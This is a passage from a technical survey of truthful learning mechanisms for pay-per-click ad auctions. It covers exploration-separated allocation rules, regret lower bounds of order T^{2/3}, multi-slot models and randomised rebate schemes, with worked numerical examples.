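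The proof doesn't depend on click probabilities, so the auction is truthful for every click sequence. In terms of Li and colleagues' bid formula, the value of learning from a paid impression is zero. Advertisers who discount future profits also have no reason to lie, as Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) point out in *Truthful learning mechanisms for multi-slot sponsored search auctions with externalities*.

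The payment formula requires exploration to be free. An advertiser that gets $c$ clicks regardless of its bid $b$ owes $b \cdot c - \int_0^b c\,dz = 0$. A price that rose with the bid would give the advertiser a reason to bid less. A flat fee would keep bidding truthful, but an advertiser whose clicks were worth less than the fee would lose money by taking part.

Advertisers can also game the free rounds by taking part only while clicks cost nothing. Devanur and Kakade suggest choosing the free rounds at random, so that nobody can pick them out. This deters advertisers who would come and go, but one can still stay for the whole run with a token bid and collect its share of free clicks, because the platform can't make that share depend on the bid.

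### How long to explore

A longer exploration phase gives away more rounds but makes the later prices more accurate. Let $b_{\max}$ be the highest bid. A free round costs the platform at most $b_{\max}$ in revenue. In a paid round the winner $i^*$ pays a price $p$ per click, which brings in $p\,\rho_{i^*}$ on average, while a platform that knew every CTR would collect the second-largest $\rho_i b_i$. If every true CTR lies within $\varepsilon$ of the observed frequency, the shortfall is

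$$\operatorname{smax}_i \rho_i b_i - p\,\rho_{i^*} \;\le\; \operatorname{smax}_i \hat\rho_i^+ b_i - p\,\rho_{i^*} \;=\; p\,(\hat\rho_{i^*}^+ - \rho_{i^*}) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\, b_{\max}.$$

The platform adds $\varepsilon$ to every estimate to ensure the first inequality holds. This way, it never underestimates the runner-up, whose score sets the price. The equality follows from the definition of $p$, and the last step holds because the winner never pays more than its bid.

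Over the whole run, the revenue regret is therefore at most about $b_{\max}(\tau + 2T\varepsilon)$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{k/\tau}$, so the first term grows like $\tau$ and the second shrinks like $T\sqrt{k/\tau}$. They are equal when $\tau^{3/2} = T\sqrt{k}$, which gives

$$\tau \approx k^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

and a revenue regret of the same order. With the logarithm put back, Devanur and Kakade set $\tau = k^{1/3}T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(kT)}$ and prove a bound of $O\big(b_{\max}k^{1/3}T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(kT)}\big)$. Babaioff and colleagues get the same rate for welfare regret, again up to logarithms.

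With ten ads and a million rounds, the formula gives about 86,500 free rounds, or 8.6% of the run. Each ad gets about 8,650 impressions, and the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.061. This is much too wide for ads with CTRs of a few per cent. Two ads with true CTRs of 2% and 4% would enter the auction at roughly 8% and 10%, so a twofold difference in quality would hardly affect the ranking. A platform that used this design would want a much smaller margin. The bound on the loss is also uninformative at this scale, because it exceeds all the revenue such ads could bring in, but the theory does establish how the loss grows with the length of the run.

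### A click that nobody saw

Because the estimates are frozen, the platform learns nothing from more than 900,000 impressions in the run of a million rounds. A small example, which comes from neither paper, shows why it can't simply use that data.

In a two-round auction, advertiser A bids 2 dollars and advertiser B bids 1 dollar. The platform uses a very simple learning rule. It shows the higher bidder's ad in the first round and keeps it for the second if the user clicks. Otherwise, the other ad gets the slot.

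Suppose A gets a click in both rounds. By the payment theorem, A's payment depends on how many clicks it would have received with lower bids. Any bid above 1 would have brought the same two clicks. With a bid below 1, the first user would have seen B's ad instead, and A's clicks would have depended on how that user reacted.

| Would the first user have clicked on B's ad? | A's clicks with a bid below 1 | A's clicks with a bid between 1 and 2 | What A must pay |
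| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 − (0 + 2) = 2 dollars |
| No | 1 | 2 | 2 × 2 − (1 + 2) = 1 dollar |

The platform showed A's ad to the first user, so nobody knows which row applies. Charging 1.50 dollars as a compromise rewards a dishonest bid in both cases. If the user would have clicked on B's ad, an advertiser in A's place who values a click at 90 cents would bid above 1 dollar and get clicks worth 1.80 dollars for 1.50. If the user would not have clicked, an advertiser who values a click at 1.20 dollars would earn 90 cents by bidding honestly, but 1.20 dollars by bidding below 1 dollar and getting a single click for free. A platform that knew B's CTR $\rho_B$ could charge $1 + \rho_B$ dollars, which would be the right price on average over the unobserved click, but $\rho_B$ is one of the numbers the platform is trying to learn.

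The same rule can also give an advertiser fewer clicks for a higher bid. Suppose that neither ad would get a click in the first round, and that A's ad would get one in the second. If A outbids B, A's ad goes first, gets no click and loses the slot to B's. If A bids less than B, B's ad goes first and gets no click, and A's ad gets the click in the second round. The allocation is therefore not monotone on this click sequence, and no payment could make it truthful there, even if the platform knew whether each ad would be clicked in each round.

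Babaioff and colleagues report that later work avoided the second fault with a deterministic rule that is monotone and has the best possible welfare regret, but that the platform still cannot compute the rule's payments. They conclude that the crucial obstacle is the missing clicks, not monotonicity.

### Which learning rules a platform can price

Babaioff and colleagues worked out exactly which deterministic allocation rules avoid both faults. Their answer for two advertisers has two conditions.

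An allocation is *pointwise monotone* if, on every click sequence and in every round, an advertiser who gets the slot would also get it with any higher bid. This is stricter than ordinary monotonicity, which requires only that a higher bid not reduce the advertiser's total clicks over the whole run. The stricter version is necessary because the platform sees clicks only on the ads it shows. If an advertiser could lose a round by raising its bid, its payment at the higher bid would depend on whether its ad would have been clicked in that round, when the platform was showing another ad.

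The other condition concerns rounds in which the platform learns something it will use. A round is *influential* if, for some bids, a different click outcome in that round would change who gets the slot in a later round. An allocation is *exploration-separated* if, on every click sequence, the bids do not affect who gets the slot in an influential round.

Under mild assumptions, a deterministic allocation rule for two advertisers can be paired with payments that make it truthful for every click sequence and charge nothing for a zero bid if and only if the rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated.

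The proof that separation is necessary follows the example with A and B. Suppose B's click in some round affects whether A gets a later round, and A could have won the earlier round instead of B by bidding more. The platform would then never see B's click. But A's payment at the higher bid depends on how many clicks A would have received at every lower bid, including those at which B's click would have mattered. So two click sequences that the platform cannot tell apart require different payments.

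Devanur and Kakade reach a matching conclusion about payments in any deterministic truthful auction with two advertisers. If an advertiser can win a round by bidding enough, the platform can't later use anything it learns about the rival in that round against that advertiser. In every other round, the platform must charge nothing. Any such auction must therefore have the same structure as their simple one, in which the platform learns only from the free rounds and charges in the rest.

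With three or more advertisers, the exact condition is looser, and Babaioff and colleagues call it *weakly separated*. It requires that if a click in some round affects what advertiser $i$ gets later, $i$ could not have changed who was shown in that round by raising its bid, though other advertisers may have been able to.

Strict separation isn't always necessary with three advertisers, as adding a third advertiser C to the two-round example shows. A and B compete for the first round as before, but if the winner gets no click, the second round goes to C instead of the loser. If A bids below 1, it now gets no clicks, whether or not the first user would have clicked B's ad. A owes 2 dollars for its two clicks in either case, and the platform can compute that. So this rule can be truthful even though the first round is influential and goes to the higher bidder. It is still a poor rule, because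 C gets the slot regardless of what C bids.

The results rest on several assumptions:

- The allocation is *non-degenerate*, meaning roughly that if a certain outcome occurs at some bid, it also occurs over a small range of bids around it. This excludes rules in which a click matters only when two bids tie exactly.
- It is *scale-free*, so that multiplying every bid by the same number changes nothing. Any rule that ranks ads by bid times estimated CTR qualifies. The general condition for three or more advertisers doesn't need this assumption, but the stricter one for two does.
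- With more than two advertisers, strict separation is necessary only if the rule also satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: a change in one advertiser's bid never moves the slot from a second advertiser to a third. The rule with C violates this. When A outbids B, the second round can pass from B to C.

The first two assumptions seem harmless for ad auctions, but the third is harder to judge. Babaioff and colleagues point out that nobody had designed bandit algorithms with it in mind, and they leave open whether a low-regret rule can satisfy both that assumption and pointwise monotonicity.

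### What separation costs

Exploration is expensive under separation because it cannot depend on the bids. Suppose two advertisers both value a click at 1 dollar and the auction runs for a million rounds. One ad has a CTR of 0.50 and the other 0.51. To learn which is which, the platform needs on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ impressions in rounds that bids do not affect. If it explores much less than that, it may well show the wrong ad half the time, losing about 5,000 dollars in welfare.

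If it explores for 10,000 rounds, it must do so whatever the bids are. Suppose instead that both CTRs are 0.50 and a click is worth 1 dollar to one advertiser and 50 cents to the other. Half of the 10,000 rounds then go to an ad worth 25 cents less per impression, for a loss of 1,250 dollars. An ordinary bandit algorithm would take the bids into account and abandon the less valuable ad much sooner.

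The same reasoning gives the general rate of $T^{2/3}$. If two ads differ by a small gap $g$, exploring too little loses about $gT$. Exploring enough takes about $1/g^2$ rounds, each of which can lose a fixed amount when the bids are unequal. The worst gap for the platform is $g = T^{-1/3}$, where the two losses are equal and both are of order $T^{2/3}$. Without incentive constraints, an algorithm explores an ad for about $1/g^2$ rounds only if the ad is close to the best, so each exploratory impression loses about $g$ and the total loss from exploration is about $1/g$. The worst gap is then $T^{-1/2}$, which gives the familiar $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

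Babaioff and colleagues prove that any deterministic, exploration-separated rule has a worst-case welfare regret of at least

$$\Omega\big(v_{\max}\,k^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\big),$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of a click. The best algorithms without incentives achieve about $\sqrt{kT}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is ten times $\sqrt{T}$. Devanur and Kakade prove a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for revenue regret with two advertisers, and they call the extra factor of $T^{1/6}$ the price of truthfulness. It applies even to auctions that collect a single bid at the start and settle all payments at the end, which gives the platform as much information as it can ever have.

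The lower bound on welfare regret is still of order $T^{2/3}$ without the scale-free assumption, though it no longer grows with the number of ads. It also holds for a platform that picks at random among several exploration-separated rules. For three or more advertisers, the bound depends on independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Babaioff and colleagues leave open whether rules that are only weakly separated could do better. The bound does not apply to randomised auctions that are truthful only on average over the platform's coin tosses, which can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

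The difference is larger still in markets with a clear best ad. Suppose the best ad's score exceeds every other by at least a fixed gap $g$, with values scaled so that the highest is 1. The welfare regret of UCB is then of order $(k/g)\log T$. Babaioff and colleagues show that a separated rule with worst-case regret of order $T^\gamma$, for some $\gamma < 1$, must have regret of at least about $g\,T^{2(1-\gamma)}$ in some of these easy markets. For $\gamma = 2/3$, this bound again grows as $T^{2/3}$. A separated rule can't use the bids to detect that one ad is far ahead and stop exploring early. A platform can do better in easy markets by exploring less, but only by accepting worse results in close ones. If it tolerates $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound in easy markets falls to about $T^{0.2}$.

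Exploration can also be spread across the run. Babaioff and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm that divides the run into blocks and, before looking at any bids, picks one round per ad at random in each block. Only clicks in those rounds count as data. In the other rounds, the platform shows each ad with a probability that depends on the bids and the counted clicks. Because the platform has seen all the clicks that count, it can calculate what those probabilities would have been at any lower bid and use them to compute the payments. The auction's welfare regret compared with always showing the best single ad is at most of order $(k\log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, even if an adversary fixes the whole click sequence in advance. This makes the auction a better fit than a single exploration phase when users' tastes change during the run.

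### Ignoring small differences

The lower bound describes a worst case, in which ads are so close in expected value that the platform struggles to tell them apart. In *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017) argue that a platform shouldn't care about such cases. They let the platform choose a resolution $\Delta$, in dollars per impression, and count no loss when it shows an ad whose expected value is within $\Delta$ of the best. They call the loss from showing all other ads $\Delta$-regret.

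Their auction, $\Delta$-UCB, has the same two phases as before. The platform shows the ads in turn for free for

$$\frac{8\,k\,v_{\max}^2 \ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

rounds, computes an upper confidence bound for each CTR, and gives every remaining round to the ad with the highest score at the second price. The exploration phase is just long enough to bring the margin of error of every score down to $\Delta/2$. An ad that trails the best by more than $\Delta$ is then very unlikely to win. Almost all of the $\Delta$-regret comes from the exploration phase, whose length grows only logarithmically with $T$.

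The auction is truthful for every click sequence by the same argument as Devanur and Kakade's. The platform must know $v_{\max}$ in advance, because if it computed $v_{\max}$ from the bids, a bid could change how long the platform explores.

Padmanabhan and colleagues defend the new measure by pointing out that the gap in the lower-bound proof shrinks as $T$ grows, which they consider rare in practice. This point is fair, since the gap between two real ads doesn't depend on how many rounds the platform plans to run. They add that a gap of $1/T$ would make even ordinary UCB show the worse ad in a constant fraction of rounds. This point is weak, because an ad that trails by $1/T$ adds almost no regret however often it appears. At the gap the proof uses, $T^{-1/3}$, UCB's regret is only about $T^{1/3}\log T$.

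Measured by ordinary welfare regret, the auction can lose up to $\Delta$ in every round, or $\Delta T$ overall. A platform that chose $\Delta$ to balance this loss against the welfare lost to exploration would set $\Delta \approx (k\ln T/T)^{1/3}$ and have regret of about $(k\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the same rate as before. With a fixed $\Delta$, worst-case regret is proportional to $T$, but regret is logarithmic whenever the best ad leads by more than $\Delta$. This doesn't contradict Babaioff and colleagues' result on clear best ads, because that result covers only rules whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than $T$.

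A fine resolution also takes many free rounds. With ten ads, a million rounds and clicks worth up to 1 dollar, a resolution of 10 cents per impression takes about 110,500 free rounds. A resolution of 1 cent takes 11 million, more than the whole run. If CTRs are a few per cent, an impression is worth only a few cents, so every ad would count as good enough at the 10-cent resolution.

Feng and colleagues also have an explore-then-commit variant, which relies on fixed values and a clear gap between the two best ads.

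### Several slots

A platform with several slots has to learn how often users click on each ad in each position. The difficulty depends mostly on how the positions relate to one another.

Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2018), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*, begin with the case where nothing relates an ad's clicks in one slot to its clicks in another. Some click sequence then contains a user who would click on advertiser A's ad in the second slot but not in the first. If a higher bid moved the ad from the second slot to the first, A would lose that click, so a truthful auction can't allow the move. They prove that a higher bid must leave an ad in the slot it already has, so bids can determine whether an ad appears but not where.

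That is a severe restriction. Suppose A and B are the two strongest of three advertisers, and the auction usually puts A on top. For some values and CTRs, putting B on top would be better by a fixed amount per round, but neither advertiser can bring that about by bidding. The welfare regret then grows in proportion to $T$, so the platform never gets closer to the best allocation.

More realistic assumptions about users ease the restriction. Das Sarma and colleagues consider the case where anyone who would click on an ad in a low slot would also click on it in a higher one. They show that a higher bid must then never move an ad down, and that a form of weak separation is also necessary. They do not find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

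Models of search advertising usually make a stronger assumption, that an ad's CTR in a slot is the ad's quality times the slot's visibility. Quality is the chance that a user who looks at the ad clicks on it, and visibility is the chance that the user looks at the slot. In the simplest version, users read from the top and stop at a point that doesn't depend on which ads they have seen.

If the platform knows the visibilities and only has to learn the qualities, the two-phase design carries over. *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues, 2014), the preprint of the 2015 article, describes it in full. During exploration, the platform rotates the ads through the $m$ slots for free and gets $m$ observations per round. It divides each click by the visibility of its slot to make clicks from different slots comparable.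 It then adds a margin of error to each quality estimate, stops updating the estimates, ranks the ads by bid times estimated quality, and charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) prices, under which each advertiser pays the value the others lose because of its presence. With one slot, the VCG price reduces to the second price.

The auction is truthful for every click sequence, and its revenue regret is of order

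$$m^{2/3}\,k^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

up to logarithms. More slots mean more revenue at stake in every free round, but also more data per round, so the regret grows more slowly than the number of slots. The bound also contains the visibility of the least visible slot, raised to the power $-2/3$. If only one user in eight looks at the bottom slot, the bound is four times as large as if everybody did, because clicks there are rare and each one has to count for eight.

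Das Sarma and colleagues found the same growth rate for welfare regret in simulations with four ads and two slots, where the platform explored for the first $T^{2/3}$ rounds. The worst-case regret was about $5.7\,T^{2/3}$, and the average was about a third of $T^{2/3}$. Their theory for this case guarantees only truthfulness on average, and it assumes that an advertiser's bid does not affect its ad's estimated quality.

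The platform may have to learn more than the qualities. Gatti and colleagues work through the combinations, and the published version gives these rates for revenue regret, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of ads and slots:

| What the platform has to learn | Truthful for every click sequence and coin toss | Truthful only on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ad quality | $T^{2/3}$ | no better rate known |
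| Slot visibility | $T$ | 0 (over clicks), or a constant (over coin tosses) |
| Both | $T$ | $T^{2/3}$ (over coin tosses) |
| Ad quality, when ads also affect how far users read, in a known way | no result | $T^{2/3}$ (over clicks and coin tosses) |
| How far each ad makes users read on | $T$ | $T$ for deterministic auctions, open for randomised ones |

In the second row, the platform doesn't need the visibilities to rank the ads. As long as higher slots are more visible, it can put the ad with the best score on top and the rest below it in order. But it does need the visibilities to compute the prices, and with strict truthfulness this alone makes the regret grow in proportion to $T$. If truthfulness on average over clicks is enough, the platform can make each advertiser's payment depend on clicks on its own ad and on the ads below it. These payments average out to the VCG prices without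 any estimate of visibility, so the platform loses nothing.

An advertiser who foresaw the clicks could still gain from a dishonest bid under these payments. In an example from the 2014 preprint, three ads with qualities of 0.5, 1 and 1 compete for two slots, and their advertisers value a click at 4, 1 and 0.5. When both displayed ads get clicks, the second advertiser pays 0.5 after an honest bid. If it had bid 3, it would have taken the top slot and *received* 1 from the platform.

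The fourth row covers the case where an ad can drive users away from the ads beneath it, so one advertiser's place on the page affects the others' CTRs. It corrects the preprint's claim of truthfulness for every click sequence in this case.

No mechanism in this group of papers achieves regret below $T^{2/3}$ when ad quality is unknown and there are several slots. Gatti and colleagues tried to adapt the two learning rules behind the $\sqrt{T}$ result for a single slot. One attempt kept separate estimates for every ad and slot, and another kept a separate list of surviving ads for each slot. None of the adaptations was monotone, so no payment rule could have made them truthful.

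## Randomised rebates that make adaptive exploration truthful

A platform that learns from the rounds it sells can't calculate truthful payments, because they depend on clicks it didn't observe. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins avoid this calculation by having the platform occasionally and secretly lower an advertiser's bid at random, then adjust payments afterwards so that everyone pays the right amount on average. The platform can then use a learning rule that responds to bids, which reduces the welfare regret of a truthful auction from order $T^{2/3}$ to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, but it must occasionally pay very large rebates.

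### One run for both the allocation and the payments

The truthful payment is $b\,x(b) - \int_0^b x(z)\,dz$, where $x(z)$ is the number of clicks at bid $z$. The platform can compute the first term because it knows the bid and counts the clicks. The integral depends on clicks at lower bids, which the platform doesn't observe. But the integral equals $b$ times the average of $x$ over $[0,b]$, so $b\,x(z)$ at a single $z$ drawn uniformly from $[0,b]$ is correct on average.

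Archer, Tardos and two co-authors had already used this trick in 2004 for auctions that a computer can run again at a lower bid. An ad platform can't do that, because each user comes only once. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins make a single run serve both purposes:

1. Each advertiser submits one bid $b_i$ for the whole run.
2. For each advertiser separately, the platform keeps the bid with probability $1-\mu$. With probability $\mu$ it replaces the bid with $b_i\,\gamma^{1/(1-\mu)}$, where $\gamma$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. If $\mu$ is small, this is almost a uniform draw between 0 and $b_i$.
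3. The platform runs its learning rule once, on the modified bids.
4. At the end, it charges every advertiser the original bid times the clicks received, $b_i C_i$. If it lowered the advertiser's bid, it also pays a rebate of $b_i C_i/\mu$.

The advertiser from the earlier payment example gets no clicks with a bid below 1 dollar, 20 clicks with a bid between 1 and 2 dollars, and 50 with any higher bid. It bids 4 dollars, and $\mu$ is 0.1.

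| What the platform does with the bid | Probability | Clicks | Charge | Rebate | Net payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it at 4 | 90% | 50 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Lowers it, but not below 2 | 4.6% | 50 | 200 | 2,000 | −1,800 |
| Lowers it to between 1 and 2 | 2.5% | 20 | 80 | 800 | −720 |
| Lowers it below 1 | 2.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average payment is 78.55 dollars. The formula gave 80 dollars for the original rule, and the two amounts differ slightly because the occasional lowering changes how many clicks the advertiser can expect.

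If a click is worth 4 dollars to this advertiser, it never loses money by bidding honestly. When its bid stands, it pays its full value for every click and breaks even, so its entire expected profit of about 113 dollars comes from the rebates.

### Why a simple random draw fails

The exponent $1/(1-\mu)$ looks like a technicality, but the auction isn't truthful without it. Suppose the platform simply replaced the bid with a uniform draw from $[0,b]$, with probability $\mu$, and paid the same rebate. The rebate would average $\int_0^b x(z)\,dz$, which is correct for the original rule. However, the expected number of clicks at bid $b$ is now

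$$\tilde x(b) = (1-\mu)\,x(b) + \frac{\mu}{b}\int_0^b x(z)\,dz,$$

and a truthful payment would have to use the integral of $\tilde x$ instead. Since $\tilde x$ is never larger than $x$, the rebate is too generous, and a higher bid makes the excess larger. In the example, an advertiser who values a click at 4 dollars and bids $b \ge 2$ would expect a profit of $128 - 32/b$. That is 120 dollars for an honest bid and 124 for a bid of 8, and it keeps rising with the bid. Changing the draw to estimate the integral of $\tilde x$ would alter the allocation again, so the estimate would still be wrong.

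Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins solve this with a recursive draw. The platform keeps the bid $b$ with probability $1-\mu$. Otherwise it draws $b'$ uniformly from $[0,b]$ and treats $b'$ as if the advertiser had bid it, keeping it with probability $1-\mu$ and otherwise drawing again from $[0,b']$, and so on. If the first draw is $u$, the advertiser's chances from then on are exactly those of someone who bid $u$ in the first place. Its expected number of clicks is therefore $\tilde x(u)$, where $\tilde x$ now describes the recursive procedure. Averaging over the first draw gives

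$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rebate}] = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{b}\int_0^b \frac{b}{\mu}\,\tilde x(u)\,du = \int_0^b \tilde x(u)\,du,$$

which is the integral that the truthful payment requires. The formula with $\gamma^{1/(1-\mu)}$ yields the same distribution of final bids in one step.

The payment theorem also requires $\tilde x$ to be monotone. If the original rule is monotone, then $\tilde x$ is too, because the platform multiplies the bid by a random fraction that doesn't depend on the bid.

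The mechanism is truthful in the same sense that the learning rule is monotone. Both properties hold either for every click sequence, in expectation over the platform's own random draws, or only on average over clicks.

The same goes for Bayesian incentive compatibility. If a higher bid brings at least as many clicks in expectation over a prior on rivals' bids, truthful bidding is a best response in that expectation. The condition must hold for the rivals' bids that the learning rule receives, after the platform has lowered some of them. So a platform that trusts its prior can use learning rules that are not monotone against every combination of rival bids. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins note that a simpler transformation, due to Jason Hartline, is enough for this weaker guarantee.

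### UCB1 is monotone on average

The task is now to find learning rules that are monotone and have low regret. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins start with a version of UCB1, the algorithm by Auer and colleagues, in which the index of an ad with $c_i$ clicks in $N_i$ impressions is

$$\frac{b_i}{b_{\max}}\cdot\frac{c_i}{N_i} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln T}{N_i}}.$$

The bonus contains $\ln T$ rather than $\ln t$, so an ad's index changes only when the platform shows the ad.

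The proof that this rule is monotone on average uses an imaginary stack of cards for each ad. The first card shows whether the ad's first impression will get a click, whenever that impression comes. The second card does the same for the second impression, and so on. If CTRs are constant and clicks are independent, reading clicks from these stacks gives the same probabilities as letting each user decide when they see the ad.

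With the stacks fixed, we can compare two runs, one in which advertiser A bids low and one in which it bids high. If we leave out A's rounds, the rivals appear in the same order in both runs, because each rival's index depends only on its own bid and cards. So A can take a round from a rival, but it can't cause one rival to replace another.

Suppose A has had the same number of impressions in both runs up to some round. Each rival's count is then also the same in both runs, so every index is the same except A's, which is higher in the high-bid run. If A wins the next round with the low bid, it also wins with the high bid. A therefore never has fewer impressions with the high bid than with the low one, and since it draws from the top of the same stack in both runs, it never has fewer clicks either. This holds for every set of stacks, so it also holds on average.

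With $\mu = 1/T$, the transformed mechanism is truthful on average over clicks and has a welfare regret of order

$$\sqrt{kT\log T}$$

for $k$ advertisers, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ of the best any algorithm can achieve without incentive constraints. If the best ad leads by a fixed gap $g$, the regret is only of order $(k/g)\log T$. The lowering adds very little to this, at most $\mu k T\, b_{\max} = k\,b_{\max}$ over the whole run.

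Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins had already found payments that make UCB1 truthful on average, but with $k$ ads and $T$ rounds, an honest advertiser could owe up to $(4k)^T$ times its bid. With two ads and ten rounds, that is about a billion times the bid. Under the rebate scheme, an advertiser never owes more than its bid for each click.

The argument with the stacks fails if the outcome depends on which user sees the ad. UCB1 then has the same fault as the earlier two-round rule. In an example from Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, an advertiser gains by lowering its bid because it then loses a round in which neither ad would get a click and wins the next, in which either would. Under UCB1, these would be rounds three and four, because it shows each ad once before bids matter.

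Say A bids 80 cents, B bids 60 cents, the highest possible bid is 1 dollar, and both ads get a click on their first showing. In round three, A wins and gets no click. Its index drops and B wins round four, so A finishes with one click. If A had bid 50 cents instead, it would have lost round three, won round four and finished with two clicks.

### A rule that is monotone for every click sequence

For the stronger guarantee, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed a learning rule called NewCB. As in Gonen and Pavlov's pool, all ads start as active and the platform drops the ones that fall too far behind, but NewCB differs in which clicks it counts.

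The platform designates one ad for each round, following a fixed rotation that doesn't depend on the bids. If that ad is still active, the platform shows it and records whether it gets a click. If the platform has already dropped that ad, it shows the first active ad on a fixed list instead and ignores the result.

For each active ad the platform keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of an impression, which it computes from the recorded clicks as

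$$b_i\left(\frac{c_i}{n_i} \mp \sqrt{\frac{8\ln T}{n_i}}\right),$$

where $n_i$ counts only designated impressions. It lets the bounds move closer together but never apart. (If a new range doesn't overlap the old one at all, it fixes both bounds at the midpoint of the old range.) Once an ad's upper bound falls below another active ad's lower bound, the platform drops that ad for good.

In any given round, the platform has the same data on an active ad regardless of the bids. So if A raises its bid, its two bounds rise in proportion, while its rivals' bounds stay the same. A's higher lower bound may eliminate some rivals sooner, but it can't keep any of them active longer. A stays active at least as long as before, because its upper bound has risen and the remaining rivals' lower bounds are no higher.

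A therefore keeps every round it would have won with the lower bid. It still gets its designated rounds, and if it was the first active ad on the list with the lower bid, it is still first when the list is shorter. This is true for any click sequence, even one that an adversary fixed in advance.

A can still push B out early, as in Gonen and Pavlov's auction, but it now pays the right price for the extra clicks, on average over the platform's random draws. NewCB, the monotone rule mentioned earlier, is itself deterministic, but a deterministic auction can't compute its payments.

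The regret is of the same order as for UCB1. By round $t$, the platform has shown each active ad as the designated ad about $t/k$ times, so it has already eliminated any ad that trails the best by much more than $\sqrt{k\log T/t}$. Summing this bound on the loss per round over all rounds gives regret of order $\sqrt{kT\log T}$. The regret bound assumes constant CTRs, but truthfulness doesn't depend on that assumption.

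With realistic CTRs, the rule learns very slowly. Suppose ten advertisers bid the maximum of 1 dollar, and two of their ads have CTRs of 4% and 2%. To drop the 2% ad by comparing it with the 4% ad, the platform needs a margin of error below 0.01. In a run of a million rounds, this would take about 1.1 million designated impressions of each ad, so NewCB would keep rotating the ads until the end. Narrower confidence bounds designed for rare clicks would help, and the monotonicity proof allows them because it requires only that the bounds scale with the bid.

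### How large the rebates get

Choosing $\mu = 1/T$ makes the welfare loss negligible but produces extreme payments. With a million rounds, an advertiser whose bid the platform lowers receives a rebate of a million times its reported value for the clicks it got, or 999,999 times that value after subtracting the charge. If the advertiser bid 1 dollar and got 10,000 clicks, the platform owes it almost 10 billion dollars. With ten advertisers, the platform lowers someone's bid in about one run in 100,000.

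A larger $\mu$ makes the rebates smaller and more frequent. On average, the mechanism lowers a bid by a fraction $\mu/(2-\mu)$. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins show that the resulting welfare loss is at most about the same fraction of the best possible welfare, for any number of advertisers.

| Chance that the platform lowers a given bid | Largest net payout, as a multiple of reported value | Largest share of welfare lost |
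| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 5.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 316 | 315 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.00005% |

The third row uses $\mu = \sqrt{k/T}$ for ten ads and a million rounds. The lowering then adds at most on the order of $\sqrt{kT}$ to the regret, so the regret is of the same order as with $\mu = 1/T$, but the largest rebate is over 3,000 times smaller. However, keeping the logarithmic regret in markets with a clear best ad requires $\mu$ to be roughly $\log T/T$, and the largest rebates are then again tens of thousands of times the reported value.

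A platform that runs many independent auctions can average out this risk, as Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins point out, but an advertiser with a single campaign can't. The advertiser makes no profit unless the platform lowers its bid, which almost never happens with $\mu = 1/T$. If it is risk-averse or ignores such a rare event, it effectively faces an auction in which it pays its own bid for every click, so its best response is to bid below value. The mechanism is truthful only for advertisers who value a tiny chance of a huge rebate at its full expected value and trust the platform to pay it.

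### Whether smaller rebates would do

Wilkens and Sivan (2010), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, asked whether another scheme could achieve the same with less risk. They considered every procedure that makes an arbitrary monotone allocation rule truthful in expectation by running it once on possibly modified bids. They measured risk by the variance and largest size of the payments, relative to the reported value of the clicks. They proved that the rebate scheme minimises both, given any lower bound above $1/e$ (about 37%) on the probability that all bids stay unchanged. It is also optimal in this range if the platform instead sets a minimum share of welfare or revenue to keep.

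A case with one advertiser shows why the rebates have to be so large. The platform sees only one run, so it can't tell how the clicks would have changed at lower bids. If the advertiser would have received no clicks at any lower bid, each click must cost the full bid, so the platform has to charge that much whenever the bid stands. But the advertiser might instead have received the same clicks at any bid, in which case it should pay nothing on average. The bid stands with probability $1-\mu$, so to return what it collects then, the platform must pay out on average $(1-\mu)/\mu$ times the reported value in the remaining cases. The rebate scheme pays this same multiple every time, which keeps the largest payment and the variance as low as possible.

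Wilkens and Sivan considered measuring risk by a bound that holds with high probability, but rejected this because ignoring rare events can greatly change the expected payment. An advertiser who ignores rare events can likewise badly misjudge its expected payment.

Their result is a worst case over all monotone rules. A platform that uses only one particular rule, such as NewCB, knows more about how clicks depend on bids and might need only smaller rebates. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins conjecture that it can't do better for bandit auctions. They also ask how much welfare a truthful auction would have to give up if the platform could never pay an advertiser.

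Wilkens and Sivan also apply the scheme to a single auction for several slots, where the platform's estimates of slot visibility may be wrong. They cite anecdotal evidence that advertisers adjust their bids to how accurate they think the estimates are. With rebates, payments depend only on the clicks that occur, so the auction is truthful even with poor estimates, as long as the platform ranks the slots correctly.

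The method achieves little when an advertiser has several ads with different values per click. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, extend the transformation to bids that consist of several numbers, but they prove that an auction of this kind can be truthful for every click sequence only if its allocation ignores the bids. They do slightly better when truthfulness is required only on average over clicks, with a rule for a single advertiser that beats a random choice among its ads if the ads differ enough in value per impression.

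### Why this doesn't contradict the $T^{2/3}$ bounds

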